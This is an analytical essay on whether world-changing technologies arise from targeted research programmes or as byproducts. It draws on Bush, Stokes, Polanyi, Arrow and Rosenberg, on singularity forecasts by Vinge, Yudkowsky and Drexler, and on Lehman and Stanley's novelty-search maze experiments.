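# Do Transformative Technologies Come from Targeted Research Programmes or as Byproducts?

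## What counts as a targeted programme, a byproduct and a singularity-like effect

Historians, economists and science officials disagree about how world-changing technologies come about. Some credit targeted programmes, meaning funded research organised around a result named in advance. The usual examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo Moon landings. Others think most such technologies are byproducts of work aimed at something else. Both sides cite the internet, which grew out of the ARPANET, a computer network that the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded.

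The disagreement also matters for forecasts of a "singularity", a change so fast that past experience stops being a guide. Some researchers expect a technology, most likely artificial intelligence (AI), to cause one, and it would help to know whether that could happen without a programme aimed at it.

### Bush, Stokes and the case for undirected research

The policy argument dates from the end of the Second World War. In November 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the US government's wartime research office, how the country could apply the lessons of war research in peacetime. In *Science The Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) argued for undirected research, which scientists do to understand something, "without thought of practical ends". Such research builds up what Bush called scientific capital, the knowledge that practical inventions draw on.

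The argument is partly statistical. Nobody can predict what a particular investigation will yield, and many important discoveries came from experiments begun for quite different reasons. But with enough investigations, some are certain to prove useful. A government should therefore support a broad range of science and let scientists choose the problems.

Later readers reduced this to the "linear model", in which basic research leads to applied research, then to development, then to a product. The political scientist Donald Stokes criticised the model in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) and in a shorter piece, *Completing the Bush Model*. His main example was Louis Pasteur, who tried to understand disease at the most fundamental level because he wanted to deal with anthrax in sheep, spoiled wine and rabies. Pasteur's research was both basic and applied, so it has no single place on a line from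 one to the other.

Stokes replaced the line from basic to applied research with a grid that asks whether work seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it. Niels Bohr's work on the structure of the atom sought understanding without being inspired by use, while Thomas Edison's work on commercial electric light was the reverse. Pasteur's work met both criteria, and Stokes called this kind of work use-inspired basic research. Applied work can also influence basic research. Irving Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for the physics of surfaces that scientists had never seen until General Electric began manufacturing electronic components.

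This weakens one argument for the byproduct view, because researchers with a practical use in mind can also make deep discoveries. It gives less support to targeted programmes than it may seem to. Pasteur had practical problems to solve, but that is a much looser condition than naming the result in advance and organising the funding around it.

The dispute is still live. In *Science: A New Golden Age*, which the White House science office intends as the successor to Bush's report, Kratsios (2026) adopts Stokes's idea and declares that the linear model no longer holds. The report also calls on the government to set clear scientific goals, arguing that the last century's greatest technical achievements came when leaders picked national priorities and found the resources. In his letter commissioning the report, President Trump lists the internet with the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and adds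 that the century's triumphs "did not happen by chance". That statement is weaker than it sounds, because work can be deliberate and well funded but aimed at something other than what it becomes famous for.

In *A better mythology for science?*, Pirtle (2026) found an inconsistency in the White House document. The document's budget annex tells agencies to favour "foundational research" over later-stage development, which puts science first again, much as Bush did.

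Bush did not expect industry to fill the gap in funding for basic research, but that premise has since weakened. According to Heng, in *Innovation Lightbulb*, US spending on basic research had reached about $129 billion by 2022, or 14.6% of all US research and development spending. Industry funded 37% of that basic research, and the federal government funded just under 40%.

### How a singularity-like effect differs from a large one

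Economists call a technology general-purpose when it keeps improving, is used across the economy and leads to further inventions. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet as examples, and argues that AI qualifies too. Much of such a technology's effect comes through the other inventions it makes possible.

Singularity-like effects are stronger changes, so fast and broad that earlier trends no longer help predict what comes next, especially when a technology speeds up its own improvement. The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the term "singularity" in this sense. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, describes an economic version as a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply as improvements cascade through the economy.

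Rapid progress in one technology does not by itself take an economy across that boundary. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012, but Nordhaus found no recent acceleration in productivity growth. The economy also runs on labour, energy and materials. If information can easily replace these, cheaper information raises growth across the economy. If it cannot, spending shifts towards whatever improves slowly, and further gains in computing eventually stop mattering. Nordhaus's tests suggested that a singularity was not near, but they used data from before the present generation of AI.

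Tadepalli (2026) gives a more exact definition in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which models AI systems that do AI research. Let A be the level of AI technology and g its growth rate. With the number of human researchers and the stock of computing hardware held fixed, an explosion occurs if each further 1% rise in A keeps raising g by at least some fixed percentage, however high A climbs. In symbols, the lower limit of d ln g / d ln A, as A goes to infinity, is above zero. This excludes bursts of progress that fade and growth that settles at a high but steady rate.

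Whether the condition holds depends on a race. New ideas get harder to find, so progress accelerates only if doubling the cumulative research effort more than doubles what that effort yields. Tadepalli applies this test to two quantities, and both must pass:

- The amount of automated research that the fixed hardware can supply rises by an estimated 1.07 doublings for each doubling of effort, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.
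- The ceiling that human-only tasks put on total research rises by an estimated 3.45 doublings, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

The supply of automated research only just passes, and an explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations.

In this model the same conditions send A to infinity within a finite time, which nothing physical does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that infinite output is impossible but a strong acceleration is not, so the equations are best read as describing runaway growth that some limit eventually ends. On the possible speed, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI research effort could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

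No past technology clearly meets this standard. The Industrial Revolution is probably the nearest precedent, since productivity growth rose after it, but people still had to design each better steam engine. The historical cases that both sides cite are therefore general-purpose technologies at best. Applying a lesson from electricity to a singularity requires a further argument that technologies that speed up their own development arise in the same way as those that don't.

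### Whose aim, and four possible origins

Whether a technology was developed deliberately can have several correct answers, because the funder, the researcher and the eventual user may each want something different. The National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) traces the aims behind green fluorescent protein, a jellyfish molecule that biologists now use to make chosen cells light up. Osamu Shimomura wanted to know why jellyfish glow and was not trying to make a research tool. Douglas Prasher wanted a luminous tag for the bacterial proteins he was studying, and he sought $200,000 from the American Cancer Society to clone the gene. He ran out of money before he could use the gene and shared it with hundreds of other scientists, including Martin Chalfie, who wanted to label proteins in worms, and Roger Tsien, who wanted better tools for biologists and produced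 the protein in new colours.

Funders and researchers can also have different aims for the same work at the same time. Stokes recounts that a *Fortune* reporter went to a 1948 meeting of the American Physical Society and found that the Office of Naval Research had supported 80% of the papers. A historian working from the Navy's accounts could classify all of that work as military research, while one working from the physicists' notebooks might classify much of it as curiosity-driven.

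A technology can have any of four origins. People may *aim at the transformative effect itself*, as a laboratory would if its founders set out to build a machine that designs better machines because they wanted the changes that would follow. They may *aim at the technology for a narrower use*, as Edison did with electric light, which turned out to be only one of electricity's uses.

A technology may be a *byproduct of other work*. In the early 1950s doctors tested the drug iproniazid against tuberculosis. It failed, but according to the National Research Council it left a number of patients "inappropriately happy", and it became the first antidepressant on the market. A technology may also come from *undirected research*. The gene-editing method CRISPR came from studies of how bacteria deal with viruses, and according to Heng those studies had no intended application.

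Byproducts and the results of undirected research are easy to confuse because nobody planned either. They differ in whether the original work had a practical target. This matters to funders because a history of many byproducts is a reason to fund many practical projects and watch for unexpected results, while a history of many results from undirected research is a reason to fund curiosity-driven research.

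Somebody must also be free to follow up a byproduct. Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, saw an odd effect, wrote it in his notebook and went back to the light bulb. Stokes reports that the economist Nathan Rosenberg thought Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had stopped to think about the effect.

The toughened glass on mobile phones shows how these categories apply and where they are hard to apply. The National Research Council recounts its history. In 1953 Donald Stookey, a chemist at the glassmaker Corning, put a sheet of photosensitive glass into a furnace with a faulty controller, which heated it to 900°C instead of 600°C. The sheet turned into a milky ceramic plate, and when it fell on the floor it bounced. Corning then started Project Muscle, a research effort to make strong glass, and in 1961 brought out a product called Chemcor. The company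 never found a steady market for it and shelved it in 1971. In 2007 Apple needed a thin, tough cover for the first iPhone within six weeks. Corning's scientists reworked the old formula to make Gorilla Glass, which was later used in hundreds of products.

Stookey's ceramic was a byproduct of work on photosensitive glass. Project Muscle was a targeted programme aimed at a narrower use. Corning could hardly have had smartphone screens in mind in 1961, though by 2007 a customer was asking for one. No single label fits "Gorilla Glass". It is better to label each step by what the people who did it and paid for it wanted at the time, and to say whose aim the label describes. Much of the disagreement over famous inventions comes from starting the story at different steps.

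### Three claims that need different evidence

People who argue about targeted programmes tend to conflate three claims. The necessity claim is that the technology will not come without a dedicated programme. The speed claim is that a programme makes it come sooner. The surprise claim is that without a programme the technology will arrive unforeseen. The necessity and surprise claims conflict, because if a programme were necessary, the technology could not arrive without one. The speed claim is compatible with either.

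One clear case of a transformative technology that had no dedicated programme refutes the general claim that such programmes are necessary. Successful programmes do little to support it. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb, but that doesn't show what would have happened without the project. Better evidence would be a technology that was feasible for decades and widely wanted, but appeared only once somebody organised a programme for it. Kratsios argues that no mid-century investor would have paid for particle accelerators. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that a targeted programme was necessary, because undirected research needs public money too. The necessity claim is harder to refute if it is limited to singularity-like effects, because there are no past cases for or against it.

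The speed claim needs evidence about dates. Bush supplied some, although he favoured undirected research. He wrote that penicillin went from the early laboratory stage to large-scale production in a fraction of the time it would have taken without government coordination. This is an interested party's estimate, since Bush had run the wartime research effort and could not observe how long penicillin would have taken without coordination. His other example is slightly better because it compares the same search before and during the war. Work on antimalarial drugs had gone on at a moderate pace for years and sped up enormously with wartime support. But the war also raised demand for the drugs, so the funding may not explain all of the increase in speed.

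Bush also qualified this point, because he thought new treatments usually start from basic studies and government coordination helps in the development phase that follows. A programme might therefore shorten the time from discovery to product without making the discovery happen much sooner. Evidence against the claim that a programme sped up a technology would include rivals who developed it at the same time without a programme, and delays caused by something other than research. Chemcor glass existed 46 years before the iPhone, and it is hard to see how a bigger glass programme would have made the phone arrive sooner.

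Testing whether an effect was a surprise requires forecasts written before the event. The National Research Council holds that nobody can predict all the outcomes of basic research, or all the kinds of knowledge that a future transformative innovation will draw on. Its account of the laser suggests that people can foresee a technology without foreseeing its effects. Colleagues told the physicist Charles Townes that his work on amplifying microwaves was a waste of the university's money. He and two co-workers built a working device in 1953. About five years later, he and Arthur Schawlow published a paper explaining that the same principle would work for visible light, and in 1960 Theodore Maiman built the first laser. Physicists had thus foreseen the device, while doubters still saw no value in it. For singularity-like effects, the forecasts that matter are those about what a technology would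 do, rather than whether it could be built.

Foresight does not depend on having a programme either. Outsiders can watch trends, and Nordhaus designed his tests so that economists could track whether growth was accelerating, regardless of whether anyone was aiming for that. A dedicated programme can also misjudge what it is about to produce.

Selection bias, the error of drawing conclusions from cases picked because they succeeded or became famous, affects the evidence for all three claims. The National Research Council chose its stories to illustrate how unpredictable research is, and politicians choose Apollo to illustrate what resolve can achieve. They seldom mention furnace accidents that led nowhere or programmes that quietly closed.

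## What writers on the singularity expected

Nobody has lived through a singularity, so the people who predicted one had to rely on trends, analogies and argument. Their forecasts are the weakest kind of evidence about where such a change would come from. But several stated years ahead whether someone would have to pursue it deliberately, and their reasoning has implications that can be checked later.

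### Vinge's four routes

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence. He expected these minds to speed up progress, including progress in building still better minds. He would be surprised, he wrote, if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, so the forecast is still open.

Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Vinge quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that someone would more likely than not build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge gave specific dates because an acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising success within thirty years.

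He listed four routes:

- Computers become superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.
- Interfaces between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

The AI route most obviously calls for a dedicated project, and Vinge expected the software to take many false starts. The network route needs no such project, because companies and universities connect computers for everyday reasons and the intelligence would be a byproduct.

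Vinge called the interface route intelligence amplification. He thought it was already under way, "in most cases not even recognized by its developers for what it is", because every improvement in how people find and share information makes them a little more capable. He also thought it was probably much easier than building AI from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He proposed projects to speed it up, such as chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers. So he didn't think a dedicated programme was necessary, but he thought recognising the goal would help.

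Biological enhancement could come from a targeted programme or as a byproduct of other work. Medical research might achieve part of it, since even a link carrying 100 bits a second into the brain would help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. Vinge's more radical idea, connecting the developing brains of animal embryos to simulated neural structures, seems unlikely to come about by accident.

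Vinge was confident because of competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which banned the work would only ensure that someone else got there first. This reasoning is most convincing where each step is useful in itself, and less so for work that has no use until the last step succeeds.

In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) dropped biological enhancement from his earlier list of routes to the singularity and added "Digital Gaia", a dense network of sensors and processors in everyday objects. He wrote that the routes together occupied hundreds of thousands of researchers, "many of them not even knowing they are part of the enterprise", and counted this breadth among the best arguments that the singularity would come. But breadth strengthens the case only if the routes can fail separately. By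 Vinge's account in 1993, AI, networks and interfaces all depended largely on better hardware, so a stall in hardware would have hurt all three. His count of researchers could also include almost any engineer, since it covers people who don't know they are contributing.

### Surprise inside a deliberate project

Vinge expected the triggering event to be a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

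In a 2008 essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge wrote that a sudden takeoff "would probably be the result of intentional research". A group might be trying out variations on a general theory when one experiment finally worked, and the world would change within hours. The takeoff would not be a byproduct, because the researchers would have wanted it, but they would not have known which experiment would produce it, or when.

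His evidence for such speed was weak. He cited the rise of humans among the other animals, and computer worms, which spread across the internet very quickly. But worms spread by copying themselves, so their speed does not show how fast software can improve.

### The case for deliberate effort

The economist Robin Hanson wanted Vinge's idea examined more closely, so he invited 34 people to comment on it for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998). Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and a two-week discussion followed on an email list. The commenters disagreed a good deal, even though people who accept such an invitation mostly take the idea seriously already.

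The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the deliberate view most bluntly: "The Singularity is when we make it." He had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", which he explained was a target date, not a prediction. Like Vinge, he guessed it would happen between 2005 and 2030. The plan was to write a "seed" AI, a program that could start out far less intelligent than a person but could improve itself. Yudkowsky also thought this would be safer than waiting, because a slower transition would leave time for wars fought with molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom).

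Yet he also believed that nearly every intelligent species reaches a singularity unless it destroys itself first. If so, a dedicated programme can't be necessary in the long run, and his argument for one is about speed and safety. He also wrote that he would have given a singularity a 5% chance when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat ran EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb. So he apparently thought an ordinary AI research project might set one off.

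Yudkowsky's target of 2005 was missed. This doesn't refute him, because the only reason may be that too few people were working towards it, but the same excuse could be made for any missed target.

Alexander Chislenko, another contributor, gave a better reason for deliberate work, which was that faster computers would not become intelligent by themselves. If engineers can model the mind of a small insect and make their machines a million times faster, he wrote, they will have "a lot of very fast insects". Building more intelligent machines takes better design methods, which either slow humans must invent or programs must evolve by trial and error. Trial and error is impractical where each trial takes a long time or a mistake could kill someone. Chislenko concluded that truly intelligent software might be the bottleneck, and that people should start developing the necessary technologies at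 once.

This is a good argument for research on AI design, but the researchers needn't be aiming at a singularity, since a company that only wants a better translation program also needs better design methods. Chislenko didn't expect a single moment of transformation.

In his own comment, Hanson raised a problem for the byproduct view. He pointed out that computers and communication tools had been making engineers more capable for decades, but chips had not started improving at a faster rate, because the design problems had also got harder. If that pattern held, intelligence amplification would lead to steady rather than runaway progress.

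In his reply, Vinge admitted to a strong emotional sympathy with Yudkowsky but took it as a reason to be careful, because many ideologies have won people over by presenting a change as both good and inevitable, whether or not it was either. He also described how deliberate effort could go badly wrong if two countries raced to build military superintelligence and took ever larger risks as the end came near. Yudkowsky's claim that aiming at the singularity is the safer course therefore depends on who pursues it.

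### General AI out of narrow systems

Others expected general AI to grow out of products built for a narrower use. In one online discussion, a participant argued that it was more likely to come from extending a working driverless car than from an academic programme. The participant said evolution had worked in much the same way, adding one specialised ability to another. Someone else added that designers would have a reason to keep extending the car, because it could serve its passengers better if it understood more of their concerns.

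The objections were good ones:

- A car needs only so much knowledge of the world to drive well.
- Engineers could add modules for walking, stacking objects and playing the guitar, and none of them would help when somebody wanted to talk to the machine.
- Evolution had millions of years to work with.
- The driverless car itself came from an academic programme.

Defenders replied that a supervising module could choose among the others. But a supervisor that can tell which ability a new situation requires already has much of what people mean by general intelligence.

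The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a more cautious version in Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), a special report from the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He expected ordinary economic and social pressures to make machines more intelligent generation by generation, so that the singularity would be "a period, not an event". He doubted it would happen before 2030. But he thought general AI needed fundamental breakthroughs. It would have to recognise objects as well as a two-year-old, use language like a four-year-old, handle things like a six-year-old and understand other people like an eight-year-old. Reaching those abilities might take ten years or a hundred. On this view, demand for useful machines steers research towards general AI but doesn't guarantee the breakthroughs it needs.

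The most developed account of this kind is the AI services model. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a text. He equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. A collection of AI services therefore becomes generally intelligent once it includes the service of creating new services, even if no single system in the collection can do everything. The speeding-up follows in three steps:

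1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore automate and speed up all of AI research, bit by bit.

Earlier writers had pictured a single agent driving AI progress by improving itself. Drexler thought this progress did not require a machine that rewrites itself, and he expected high-level AI services to come before any such agent. In a 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he had already described agents as useful products of the technology rather than its centre. As evidence that AI was beginning to help improve AI, he pointed to programs from 2017 that searched for better neural-network designs and training methods, although people still had to define what the programs searched through.

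The three steps are valid, but the first assumes that AI can eventually do everything people do, which is much of what sceptics deny. The model describes how the technology would be organised, not what its builders would want, so a company could pursue a complete set of services as deliberately as NASA pursued a Moon landing. Drexler suggested shifting research effort towards automating AI research, and a funder who took that advice would be running something close to a targeted programme.

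Four years later, Drexler (2023) compared the model with events in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single large language model, trained on huge amounts of text, could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers then adapted it to particular jobs. This is nearly the reverse of the order in the driverless-car argument. Drexler thought his model still fitted quite well, since people were using AI as services and AI was already helping to train AI, but he conceded that general agents looked easier to build than he had supposed. His model is a less precise guide than it first appeared, because it fits both the outcome he expected and something close to the opposite.

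### The internet as a premise

Vinge's account supports the byproduct side of the dispute over the internet. He took "the very anarchy" of the internet's development as evidence of its potential, and thought the internet might bring on the singularity before any of the other projects he recommended. He believed that administrators of complicated computer systems already depended on the "group mind" of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, to keep those systems from breaking down.

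People who favour targeted programmes point to government funding of the ARPANET. Yudkowsky and Chislenko did not use this precedent in 1998.

Each reading assumes something about what the network's funders wanted. The internet supports the byproduct view if they wanted something quite different from what it became, and the case for programmes if they were aiming at roughly that outcome. The anarchy Vinge described can't settle the matter, because uncontrolled growth in the 1990s is no evidence of why anyone paid for a network. Government funding alone can't settle it either.

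There was little evidence on the separate question of whether a network could itself become intelligent. In 2007 Brooks asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network. Norvig said it had not, though his answer covered only one company's network. In the same *IEEE Spectrum* report, Vinge admitted that the internet route was the most likely to leave people arguing over whether the singularity had happened at all.

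### What each forecast would lead one to observe

Vinge suggested that as a singularity approached, automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. If no singularity was coming, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work. As another sign, he suggested in 1998 that the most powerful software might come to resemble animals more than conventional programs, with behaviour that its engineers could not fully predict. Neural networks, which developers train instead of writing line by line, fit that description fairly well.

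All of these signs could appear whether or not anyone was aiming at a singularity, so observations on which the forecasts differ are more useful.

| Expectation | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody must aim at the singularity | Groups with that stated goal pull ahead, and more so as their funding grows | Groups with narrower aims get as far at about the same time |
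| Faster hardware is not enough | Known methods run faster on bigger computers but gain few new abilities | Known methods keep gaining abilities as computers grow |
| Networks wake up | Large networks show abilities that nobody designed | Networks grow enormously and show none |
| General AI grows out of narrow products | Successful products gradually take on unrelated tasks | General systems come first, and developers adapt them to narrow jobs |
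| Services come before general agents | AI automates much of AI research before a capable general agent exists | A capable general agent comes first and then automates the research |

Whether superintelligence would come as a surprise has to be tested separately. Anders Sandberg, another contributor to the 1998 symposium, doubted that anyone would develop it in isolation. He expected plenty of earlier research, rival groups and prototypes, which would give outsiders some warning. Vinge expected even insiders to have no warning, so a test of his view should check the forecasts that the laboratories' own researchers made about their next systems.

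## Theory and simulation: when aiming at a goal helps and when it hinders

Vinge and his critics were arguing about one kind of technology. British scientists were already arguing in the 1930s about whether research in general goes better when someone directs it at a goal.

### Polanyi against Bernal

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal wanted science to be organised around society's needs. In *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal (1938) wrote that science gives people the means to satisfy their material needs. The war seemed to strengthen his case. At a London conference in January 1943, he said that wartime organisation had taught scientists, for the first time, how to work rapidly and effectively.

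Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, thought that guiding science towards social benefits was "impossible and indeed nonsensical". In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compared research to a jigsaw puzzle that a team must finish as fast as possible. If each helper takes a share of the pieces away to work on alone, few of those pieces will fit together. If one person directs everybody, the team is only as good as that person. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, because each can see the next steps that the others have made possible. Scientists do the same by reading each other's results, and nobody has to know the finished picture in advance.

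Polanyi's puzzle analogy supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. In his story, someone has already chosen the puzzle, hired the helpers and decided that speed matters. A targeted programme could do the same and still let the helpers pick their own pieces. The argument is strong against a director who assigns every step, but much weaker against a funder who sets the goal and leaves the method to the researchers.

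Polanyi also argued against naming the result in advance, because scientists cannot foresee how a discovery will be used. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC discussion programme, and neither could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi added that Einstein could not have foreseen the bomb either, because another dozen or more major discoveries had to come first.

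This is good evidence that no planner in 1905 could have foreseen nuclear energy and steered physics towards it. But the Manhattan Project had been working towards the bomb for years by the time Polanyi and Russell went on air, so specialists could see the goal well enough near the end of the chain of discoveries.

He also described an attempt at central guidance in 1945, when the committee that distributed British university grants asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. The Society's committees deliberated for a year and recommended seven new schools of research, with almost no effect on the universities. Polanyi thought this showed that a central authority can't improve on scientists' own choices, but it is weak evidence because the Society could only make recommendations.

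Polanyi's claim was also narrower than it sounds, because he excluded research in industrial and government laboratories. Fehér explains that Polanyi separated pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, from applied science, which seeks useful knowledge. Work like Pasteur's seeks both. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate.

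### Uses that the inventors did not foresee

The economist Nathan Rosenberg thought the unpredictability went well beyond pure science. His *Uncertainty and Technological Change* collects cases in which people had a working device and still misjudged what it was for. Guglielmo Marconi expected steamship companies and navies to use radio for private messages, and did not think of broadcasting. Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to the telephone business. In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable carried 138 conversations at once. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, which carried laser light, opened in 1988 with room for 40,000.

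Rosenberg gave several reasons for these mistakes:

- New devices are usually crude. Few customers wanted a computer that filled a room and relied on 18,000 vacuum tubes, so low forecasts of demand were reasonable for that machine.
- Their value depends on other inventions. The laser was no use to telephone companies until optical fibre had improved.
- People tend to see a new technology as a supplement to the old one. Early railway promoters thought of their lines as feeders for canals.
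- Inventors are often solving a narrow problem. The steam engine began as a pump for flooded mines.

He called this evidence anecdotal, and he chose many of the cases because they showed failed foresight. But he also described how David Sarnoff, who later ran the radio company RCA, had a clear vision of music and news reaching every household, so an inventor's failure to foresee a technology's uses doesn't prove that everyone else failed too. In a published comment on the paper, the economic historian Joel Mokyr added that earlier generations had imagined many futures, such as routine space travel, but mostly the wrong ones.

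All this supports the surprise claim, at least for a technology's effects. It bears much less on whether a programme is necessary, since people built the steam engine deliberately, for a narrower use than it later had. Rosenberg thought it hazardous for a government to commit early to one large project, and preferred funding a mixed portfolio and making decisions in stages.

### Work that no firm will pay for

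The main economic argument for public funding comes from Richard Nelson's 1959 paper on basic research and from Kenneth Arrow. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated invention as the production of information, and argued that markets handle information badly for three reasons:

- *Risk.* Nobody can predict what research will produce, and no one can sensibly insure it, because a researcher who is paid for failing has little reason to succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow thought this an imperfect solution.
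- *Ownership.* Suppose tests show that a metal resists heat. The discoverer can hardly charge everyone who relies on that fact, or every inventor whom it prompts to test similar metals. Selling the information is awkward too, since buyers can't judge its value until they know it, and by then they have it for nothing.
- *Indivisibility.* Passing on a discovery costs little, so society gains most if everyone can use it freely. But then the discoverer earns nothing.

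Firms will therefore do too little research. Nelson argued similarly that basic research often proves useful in many fields, while the firm that pays for it works in only a few of them. *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 1998) adds that a company will hesitate to stake most of its money on one project that will probably fail, while a government pools the resources of a whole society and can survive the loss.

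These are reasons to spend public money, but most of them don't settle whether anyone should specify the result in advance. A government could accept them all and still give the money to Polanyi's self-directed scientists. Arrow's "strong case for centralized decision making" was about how to distribute information that is costly to pass on, not how to choose research goals.

Scale and coordination do sometimes favour a programme. A project may be too big for any firm and useless if left half finished. Rosenberg pointed out that better power stations do little to lower the price of electricity until somebody also improves the transmission lines. Separate companies may each wait for the other to act first, whereas a programme can pay for both improvements at once.

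*A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reviews the work of Terence Kealey, who rejects the case for public funding altogether. He argues that countries spend more on research because they have grown rich, and denies that spending a higher share makes them richer. Kealey may be right about that correlation, but Arrow's argument doesn't depend on it, and measurements of spillovers from particular grants are a better test.

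Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, revised part of his earlier account. He had once assumed that basic researchers took little interest in applications, but his study of the transistor changed his mind. He now thought that most modern research, even in universities, is in fields defined by their practical purpose. If so, the pure science that Polanyi wanted to protect is a fairly small part of all research.

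Nelson also came to think that researchers often cannot estimate the odds of different outcomes, because they have not imagined the path events will take. He described technical progress as an evolutionary process in which rival groups try different approaches and competition selects the winners afterwards. Good scientific understanding helps inventors look further ahead and avoid some dead ends, but they can almost never see the whole route. This suggests that aiming at a goal works best where people can tell whether they are getting closer.

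### Searching for novelty instead of the goal

In *Abandoning Objectives*, the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011) tested what happens when getting closer to a goal is a misleading sign of progress. They simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze in a fixed time. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for the distance to nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm scored every network, bred new networks from the best ones with random changes, and let them grow more complex over time.

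In the goal-seeking version, a robot scored more the nearer it finished to the goal. The alternative, novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new. It works as follows:

1. Create a population of simple networks and let each one drive a robot through the maze.
2. Record where each robot stops.
3. Give it a novelty score, which is the average distance from its stopping point to the *k* nearest stopping points of other robots. In symbols, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the *i*-th nearest neighbour. The comparison covers the current population and an archive of earlier robots.
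4. Add the robot to the archive if its score is above a threshold, so that later robots gain little by returning to the same place.
5. Breed new networks from those with the highest scores.
6. Stop if a robot has finished within five units of the goal. Otherwise, repeat.

Rewarding robots for getting close to the goal fails when a corridor runs towards the goal but stops at a wall just short of it. A robot that ends up there scores well. To reach the goal, its descendants would have to learn a route that leads away at first, but robots that get only partway along it score worse, so the algorithm discards them and the population stays stuck behind the wall. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull and loosens only when you push your fingers further in. Novelty search stops rewarding robots for reaching the dead end once a few have been there.

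They ran each method 40 times on each maze, and added a control in which the algorithm chose parents at random.

| Scoring rule | Medium maze: runs solved | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Novelty search took an average of 18,274 robot trials to solve the medium maze, compared with 56,334 for goal-seeking. On the hard maze, choosing robots by how close they got to the goal worked no better than choosing them at random.

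Lehman and Stanley then tried a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres when the algorithm rewarded distance. Early robots all fall over, so rewarding distance favours the one that falls furthest forward, which may be no closer to walking than the others.

A companion paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), argues more generally that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". If that is true of technology, a singularity would be an extreme case, and people who aimed directly at it would have little idea which current work brought it nearer.

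### How far the mazes resemble research

Lehman and Stanley chose mazes because they wanted a task that misleads a search aimed at the goal, and they designed the hard maze to be especially misleading. In a maze without misleading dead ends, closeness to the goal would be a reliable guide. The experiment shows that a sensible-looking measure of progress can be counterproductive, but it doesn't show how often real research resembles the hard maze. The walking robot is somewhat better evidence because other researchers already used that task as a test, although Lehman and Stanley expected it to be misleading too.

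Novelty search also did badly when there was too much empty space to explore. With two of the hard maze's outer walls removed, it succeeded in only 5 runs out of 100, not significantly different from goal-seeking's 2. A robot inside the walls has to learn to steer to reach anywhere new, but outside them it can find a new place by setting off at a slightly different angle.

In another test on the enclosed hard maze, the researchers recorded each robot's position 200 times instead of once. This made the range of possible behaviours vastly larger, but novelty search did about as well as before, so a large range alone does not make it fail. Novelty search seems to need a setting in which doing something new requires skill. Polanyi thought science was such a setting, because referees and colleagues reject work that is implausible or trivial. Without that scrutiny, open research could produce endless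 new results that lead nowhere.

Novelty search also relied on human judgement. The experimenters counted two robots as different if they stopped in different places, which is a sensible choice for a maze. When they instead compared robots by how close each had come to the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Funders of open research must similarly decide what counts as interestingly new.

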